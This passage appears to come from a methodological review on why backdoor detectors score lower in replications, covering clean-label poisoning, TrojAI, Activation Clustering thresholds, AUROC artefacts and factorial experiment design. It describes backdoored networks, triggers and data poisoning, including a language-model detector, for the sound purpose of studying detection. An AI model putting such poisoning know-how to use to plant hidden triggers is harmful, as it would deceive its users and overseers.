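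Measurements that fit an explanation may still have another cause. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images removed the label-consistent backdoor, a clean-label attack, much better at a poisoning ratio of 10% than at 5%. They suspected that a network trained on more poisoned images fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. To check this, they measured the backdoored networks' accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning, which was 99% at the 5% ratio and 92% at the 10% ratio.

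The measurement supports the idea that the second network had more to learn, but the reason may be specific to this attack. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack at a 10% poisoning ratio puts the trigger on every training image in the target class. If that class is "bird", the training set contains no birds without a trigger, and the network may fail to recognise one. Misclassifying most clean birds would lower overall accuracy by up to ten points, which is more than the seven-point drop. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the network to recognise an entire class. A dirty-label attack at the same ratio leaves clean birds in the training set, so this explanation would not apply.

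Researchers who publish a comparison usually include a detector of their own. They have more reason to investigate a poor result from their own detector than from an older one. The explanation for a weak baseline may therefore get less scrutiny than any other claim in the paper.

### Testing on networks that the developers have not seen

In the TrojAI programme, the organisers choose the victim models, so developers can't pick networks or triggers that suit their detector, and every submission faces the same test. Pang and colleagues describe it as a closed contest with more than 10,000 backdoored networks for images, text and other data, in which participants don't know which attacks the organisers used. But they point out that hiding the attacks makes it hard to tell which kinds of backdoor a detector misses. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so the contest can't test how a detector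 copes with an attacker who adapts to it.

The submissions gave the organisers a large collection of working detectors for further experiments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how members of the test team from three US institutions (NIST, APL and SEI) studied how detectable low-ASR backdoors are and how sensitive the detectors were to different kinds of AI model and to changes in parameters. Researchers who publish comparison tables propose some of the same factors as causes of the gaps, but here outside evaluators studied them using other teams' detectors.

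The test team also asked how far the detectors were overfitted to the leaderboard. Hidden networks do not completely prevent this, because developers learn something from each score. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the organisers test each on 100 networks. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

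or four percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. On new networks it would fall back to 80%, so a replication could report a loss of seven points even if both tests were run perfectly.

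## Finding the cause of a gap and judging the original claim

When a detector scores lower in a replication than in the original paper, it is tempting to conclude that the published claim is wrong. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The replication tested the claim under the conditions the authors had in mind, with the same measure.
2. The victim models contained working backdoors.
3. The replicators' detector computes the same thing as the original.
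4. The difference is larger than chance would produce.

If any of these four premises is false, the lower score may not count against the claim at all. Someone who thinks each premise is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, should put the probability that all four are true at $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Defeating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching conditions | Same network variant, trigger, number of poisoned images per class and scoring rule | One of these differs, or the paper leaves it open |
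| Working backdoors | High ASR and normal clean accuracy in every victim model | Low ASR in some of them |
| Faithful detector | Both versions give the same scores on the same network | Different scores, or a different decision rule |
| More than chance | Repeated training runs, with a gap far outside their spread | A single run, or the wide intervals that ten models give |

The second premise failed in Abad and colleagues' tests on MNIST. Model detectors caught few of the Narcissus and AdvDoor networks, but both attacks had a low ASR on that dataset, so Abad and colleagues considered the low detection rate reasonable. Sample detectors have the same problem when a trigger works only some of the time. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether a language model's output still agrees with that of a smaller draft model. An input whose trigger fails to activate the backdoor passes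 this check and counts as a miss. Such misses made up at most 0.3% of triggered inputs in the main experiments because the attacks almost always worked. With a backdoor that responds to only 60% of triggered inputs, a detector that caught every activation and nothing else would have a TPR of 60%.

The third premise can fail even if the code has no bugs. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a modified version of Activation Clustering. It reduces the activations with principal component analysis instead of independent component analysis, and it flags the smaller cluster only if that cluster contains at most 35% of the class. A failure of this version is weak evidence against the retraining test that Chen and colleagues proposed.

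Tamang's results also show how much chance can matter. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, the detector flagged no clean CIFAR-10 images in three runs, but 3.5% and 3.0% of them in the other two. One team could therefore correctly report a false positive rate of zero and another a rate of 3.5%.

### Three readings of a gap

The first possible explanation is that the replicators made a mistake. A detector works only if every part of it works, so a mistake is much more likely to lower its score than to raise it. The original authors also had months to find their bugs, while a replicating team may have had a week. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, who tried to reproduce published AI research in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, concede that their code may contain errors and that they may have misunderstood some of the concepts.

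Another explanation is that both teams measured correctly but the claim holds only under the original conditions. This is most convincing when the detector's formula shows where it will fail. For example, a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poison must fail when poison makes up most of the class. The team can test this explanation by restoring the original condition, which should bring the score back to the published level.

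The original result may also have been overstated, without any dishonesty. If researchers try several seeds, thresholds and settings and publish the best result, new runs will usually fall short of it. Conferences may add to this effect by favouring papers with high figures. According to Gundersen and colleagues, Belz and colleagues found that replications in natural language processing under the same conditions gave worse results more often than better ones. Both selection of good results and mistakes by replicators would produce this pattern, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

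Three tests can separate these readings:

| Test | If the replicators' detector has a bug | If the claim holds only under the original conditions | If the result was overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' detector on their released networks | Published figure | Published figure | Published figure or lower |
| Replicators' detector on the same networks | Lower than with the authors' code | Same as with the authors' code | Same as with the authors' code |
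| Authors' detector on new networks, trained with the authors' code | Published figure | Published figure | Lower |

The third test matters most for the charge of overstatement, because the released networks may be the ones on which the detector did best. A low score in this test does not prove overstatement, since the released training code may lack a step used for the paper. A mistake in the replicators' training code is also hard to tell from a change of conditions, because both produce networks that differ from the original ones. In that case, comparing the two training programs line by line is more useful than another experiment.

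A gap can have more than one cause. A detector with a published score of 95% might average 91%, and a bug might account for the rest of the drop to 80% in a replication.

### Checking the cheap explanations first

A team can run the authors' code on a network they have released, such as the sample network in the Neural Cleanse repository, without training anything. If the code does not reproduce the published score, the team should find out why before training any networks. If it does, the team can run its own version of the detector on the same network and compare the scores.

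The next check is to measure the ASR and clean accuracy of every victim model, which takes one pass through the test images. Both figures are necessary because a network that puts most images in the target class has a high ASR whether or not it has learned the trigger. Tamang also trained networks on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays in two classes. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, all five networks had an ASR of about 100%, but one had a clean accuracy of only 46.8%, less than the 64.2% it would get by always choosing the more common class.

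The team should then count the poisoned images in each class instead of relying on the stated percentage. This count largely explains Tamang's main result. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, Activation Clustering caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in each run, but none of the 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The X-ray target class was 28% poison, below the detector's limit of 35%, while the CIFAR-10 target class was 50% poison, so even a perfect split would have exceeded the limit.

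Tamang checked the saved output and found that the detector had flagged none of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in any of the five runs, which fits this explanation. But he did not inspect the clusters, so it is unknown whether they separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

The team should compare raw scores before comparing verdicts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. It flagged two of six clean models, but their scores were only 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, and both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any of the backdoored models. The original false positive rate came from models with a single training recipe, so a team with a different recipe could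 have got a worse rate from the same code.

Raw scores also help with a result that Tamang leaves unexplained. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 0.934 at a poisoning ratio of 1% to 0.545 at 10%. Tamang calculated it after replacing each image's score with its percentile rank within its class. This conversion limits the AUROC, because every clean class now has high-ranking images too. At a ratio of 10%, the poisoned images can at best fill the top half of the target class, with an average percentile of 75%. They then outrank all 5,000 clean images in that class but only 75% of the 40,000 in the other classes, so even a perfect ranking gives

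$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 0.75 + 5{,}000 \times 1}{45{,}000} = 0.78 .$$

The same calculation, worked backwards, gives the AUROC within the target class alone:

| Poisoning ratio | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | Within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |

Most of the drop between 1% and 5% comes from the scoring. The drop at 10% is mostly real, probably because half of the target class is then poisoned, and clean and poisoned images get similar scores at that point. On the X-rays, the reported AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.894 while the highest possible value fell from 0.986 to 0.900, so the ranking stayed almost perfect. A replicator who compared only the reported figures would have seen a decline on both datasets.

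If none of these checks explains the gap, the team has to train new networks and change one factor at a time, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with poisoning attacks. This step takes the most compute, and the team can still reach the wrong conclusion if two factors interact.

### When two changes do more together

In this invented example, a model detector catches 95% of backdoored networks in the original setup. A replicating team rewrites the attack code and also uses a lower poisoning ratio, and its detection rate is only 50%. To find the cause, it tests all four combinations:

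| | Original ratio | Lower ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack code | 95% | 75% |
| Rewritten attack code | 90% | 50% |

The rewritten attack alone lowers the detection rate from 95% to 90%, and the lower ratio alone lowers it to 75%. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both changes would be 70%. The actual rate is 50%, so the other 20 points of the drop come from the combination. This could happen if the rewritten attack draws a fainter trigger, which networks still learn well from many examples but not from a few.

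How much of the 45-point gap a team attributes to each factor depends on where it starts. If the team starts from the original setup and changes one factor at a time, changing the attack code loses 5 points and changing the ratio loses 20. That leaves 20 points unexplained, which the team may wrongly blame on the original authors. If the team starts from the replication and restores one factor at a time, the attack code gains 25 points and the ratio gains 40, which adds up to more than the whole gap.

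Varying one factor at a time can miss an effect that depends on two factors changing together. Box, in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, describes a bearing whose life increased fivefold when engineers raised two design factors together. He thinks the improvement went unnoticed for decades because most engineers varied one factor at a time. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* recommend a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. This design also uses the data efficiently, because every network contributes to the estimate of each factor's effect.

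Testing for an interaction can take little extra work. If the replication differs from the original in only two respects, a team that has changed each of them separately already has results for all four combinations. But the team should measure the original setup itself instead of copying the published 95%, or any other difference between the two teams will look like part of the interaction. Five factors would give 32 combinations, so a team should start with the two most likely causes.

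The interaction is harder to measure than either separate effect because it combines the errors of all four cells. With $n$ networks per cell, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.50 \times 0.50}{n}} .$$

With 50 networks per cell, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 41 points for the interaction, so the interaction could still be zero. With 200 per cell, the standard error is about 5 points and the interval is roughly 9 to 31. An 80% chance of detecting the interaction would take about 113 networks per cell, or 450 in total. Sample detectors can need far fewer, because each network gives a detection rate instead of a single yes or no. If that rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, ten runs per cell give a standard error of 2.5 points.

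The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to combine the effects. The odds of detection in the four cells are 19, 9, 3 and 1 to 1. The rewritten attack multiplies the odds by 9/19 and the lower ratio multiplies them by 3/19, so without an interaction the expected odds are 1.42 to 1, or a detection rate of 59%. The observed rate is 50%, so on this scale only 9 points come from the interaction. The team should choose the scale before it sees the results.

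### What a replication report should state

Gundersen and colleagues give some evidence on which missing details hinder replication. They chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they had the necessary data and hardware, spending up to 40 hours on each. They fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. Six other attempts failed, and five gave no result.

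They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with shared code and data (86%), but five of the 15 with data alone (33%). The difference is large, but with so few papers it could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p = 0.06$).

The team recorded 20 types of problem. In five studies, the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and four papers did not explain how the data was split for training and testing. The team reproduced none of the studies with either problem, but it at least partly reproduced all four studies whose code did not specify random seeds. This does not show that seeds are unimportant, because the team could find missing seeds only in code that it had, and it reproduced studies more often when it had the code.

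For a backdoor detector, documenting the data includes documenting the poison. A replication report should state:

- the exact claim under test, and whether the team ran the authors' code or wrote its own;
- the dataset version, preprocessing and division of the data, with lists of the poisoned images and of the clean images that the detector received;
- the trigger, as a file, and the number of poisoned images in each class;
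- the network variant, training recipe and seeds, with the ASR and clean accuracy of every network, including the clean controls;
- the exact version of the code and any changes to it (Tamang, for example, reports replacing a matrix routine that ran out of memory);
- the detector's settings and threshold, and how the team chose them;
- the raw scores, the counts behind every rate, the spread over repeated runs and the running time;
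- which explanations for the gap the team tested, and which are guesses.

Several of these items also appear in recent checklists. Besides repeated runs, Abad and colleagues recommend reporting running times and results without an attack. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of research on finding software vulnerabilities, includes dataset versions, preprocessing, data splits and configurations in its minimum reporting list.

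Authors fill in checklists themselves, a weakness that *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) criticises. It argues that the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, "verifies intention, not execution". The checklist in *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, is an example. The authors answer "yes" when asked whether they disclose everything needed to reproduce the main results, and justify this with one sentence listing the kinds of detail in the paper. The answer may well be correct, but a reader has to try the experiment to find out.

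Saved outputs let other researchers check an explanation for a gap instead of relying on assurances. For example, anyone with the cluster assignments from Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs could test in minutes whether the 35% limit was the only thing that stopped the detector from finding the poison.
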